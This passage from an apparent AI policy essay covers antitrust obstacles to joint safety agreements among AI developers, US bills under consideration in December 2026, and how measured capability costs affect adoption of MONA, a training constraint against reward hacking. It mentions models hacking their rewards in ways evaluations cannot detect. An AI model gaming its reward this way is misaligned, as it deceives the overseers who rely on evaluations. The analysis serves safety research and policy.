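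The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If a court accepts their reading of the law, a developer acting alone could legally adopt a constraint that makes its models less capable, though it would lose ground to its rivals. It could not legally agree with those rivals to adopt the constraint together.

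Measurements of capability cost could matter in such a case. If companies agreed on a constraint with a multiplier of 2, customers would get each improvement about five months late, and the plaintiffs could use that figure as evidence of harm. If the constraint improved intended performance, the companies could use the measurements in their defense. A court might also view a shared technical standard differently from a shared decision to slow down, but the complaint concerns only a decision to slow down.

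Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate or issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. In September, an exemption looked unlikely to win political support. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

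Members of an agreement would also fall behind any competitor that had not signed, by the full lag. The Trump administration wants American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones.

Members would have to trust one another, too. A rival can test a released model, but the tests do not reveal how many steps of reward its developer used in training. Monitoring the largest training runs would help only if the rules were updated to keep up with progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that as efficiency rises, reaching a given capability takes less hardware. With a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, a compute threshold that just catches a dangerous training run this year would miss a run next year that produced an equally capable model with one-sixth of the compute.

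### Legislation

A law could bind every company that sells in a country, without needing an agreement between them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

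Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluations alone might do little to encourage developers to adopt a constraint such as MONA. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for hacks that nobody knows how to detect, so a developer could give up capability to use it and get the same evaluation result as a rival that did not. Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent hidden hacks, at least where victims could trace the harm to the model, because developers would pay for the damage whether or not a test had predicted it.

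Outside auditors could also help if they examined the training procedure as well as the finished model. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. They also say that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The administration's position has changed markedly since September, when President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

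Developers who want to share the burden of safety through common rules may still resist strict rules that would make that burden larger. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. One critic, Hashim (2026), argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

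### Does measuring the cost help?

A developer who knows only that the multiplier lies between 1.1 and 10 has to allow for a lag of three weeks to 15 months. A cautious company will plan for the longest lag and refuse the constraint. If an experiment puts the multiplier at 1.3, the lag is less than two months, which a company can build into its schedule. Regulators can also use the result to check a company's claim that a rule would ruin it.

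Researchers already use small measured losses in capability to promote their methods. *Alignment Pretraining* presents its average loss of at most 4 percentage points as a reason for developers to add examples of well-behaved AI to their data. It also notes that the method needs no change to the model's design or training algorithm, and that most of the benefit remains when developers add the examples only in the last tenth of base training. A developer could therefore try it on an existing model without starting again. These practical advantages may persuade a company as much as the small loss does.

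The opposite worry is that developers will give a precise cost more weight than a vague benefit. Suppose a five-month delay would cost a company $2 billion, and a serious undetected hack would cost it $40 billion. The constraint is worth adopting on financial grounds if it lowers the probability of such a hack by more than 5 percentage points. The company can estimate the $2 billion from the multiplier, but nobody can yet say whether myopic training would lower the probability by 1 point or by 10. With a firm figure only for the cost, an executive can easily argue against adopting the constraint.

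Early estimates make this worse because they tend to be too high. If the first, poorly tuned experiment gives a multiplier of 5, the implied lag is 11 months. Companies may then lose interest in the method, even though better tuning could have reduced the multiplier to 1.5 and the lag to less than 3 months.

Measuring the cost of a constraint seems more likely to help its adoption than to hurt it. A company that would reject a constraint because of a large estimated cost would probably also abandon it after the first disappointing training run, so hiding the estimate would gain little. A constraint with a small cost may never be tried unless someone has shown that the cost is small. The main danger is that researchers will present an estimate from untuned models as final, or publish a cost multiplier without measuring the safety gained. They can avoid both mistakes by reporting how thoroughly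 they tuned each model and how often it still hacked its reward.
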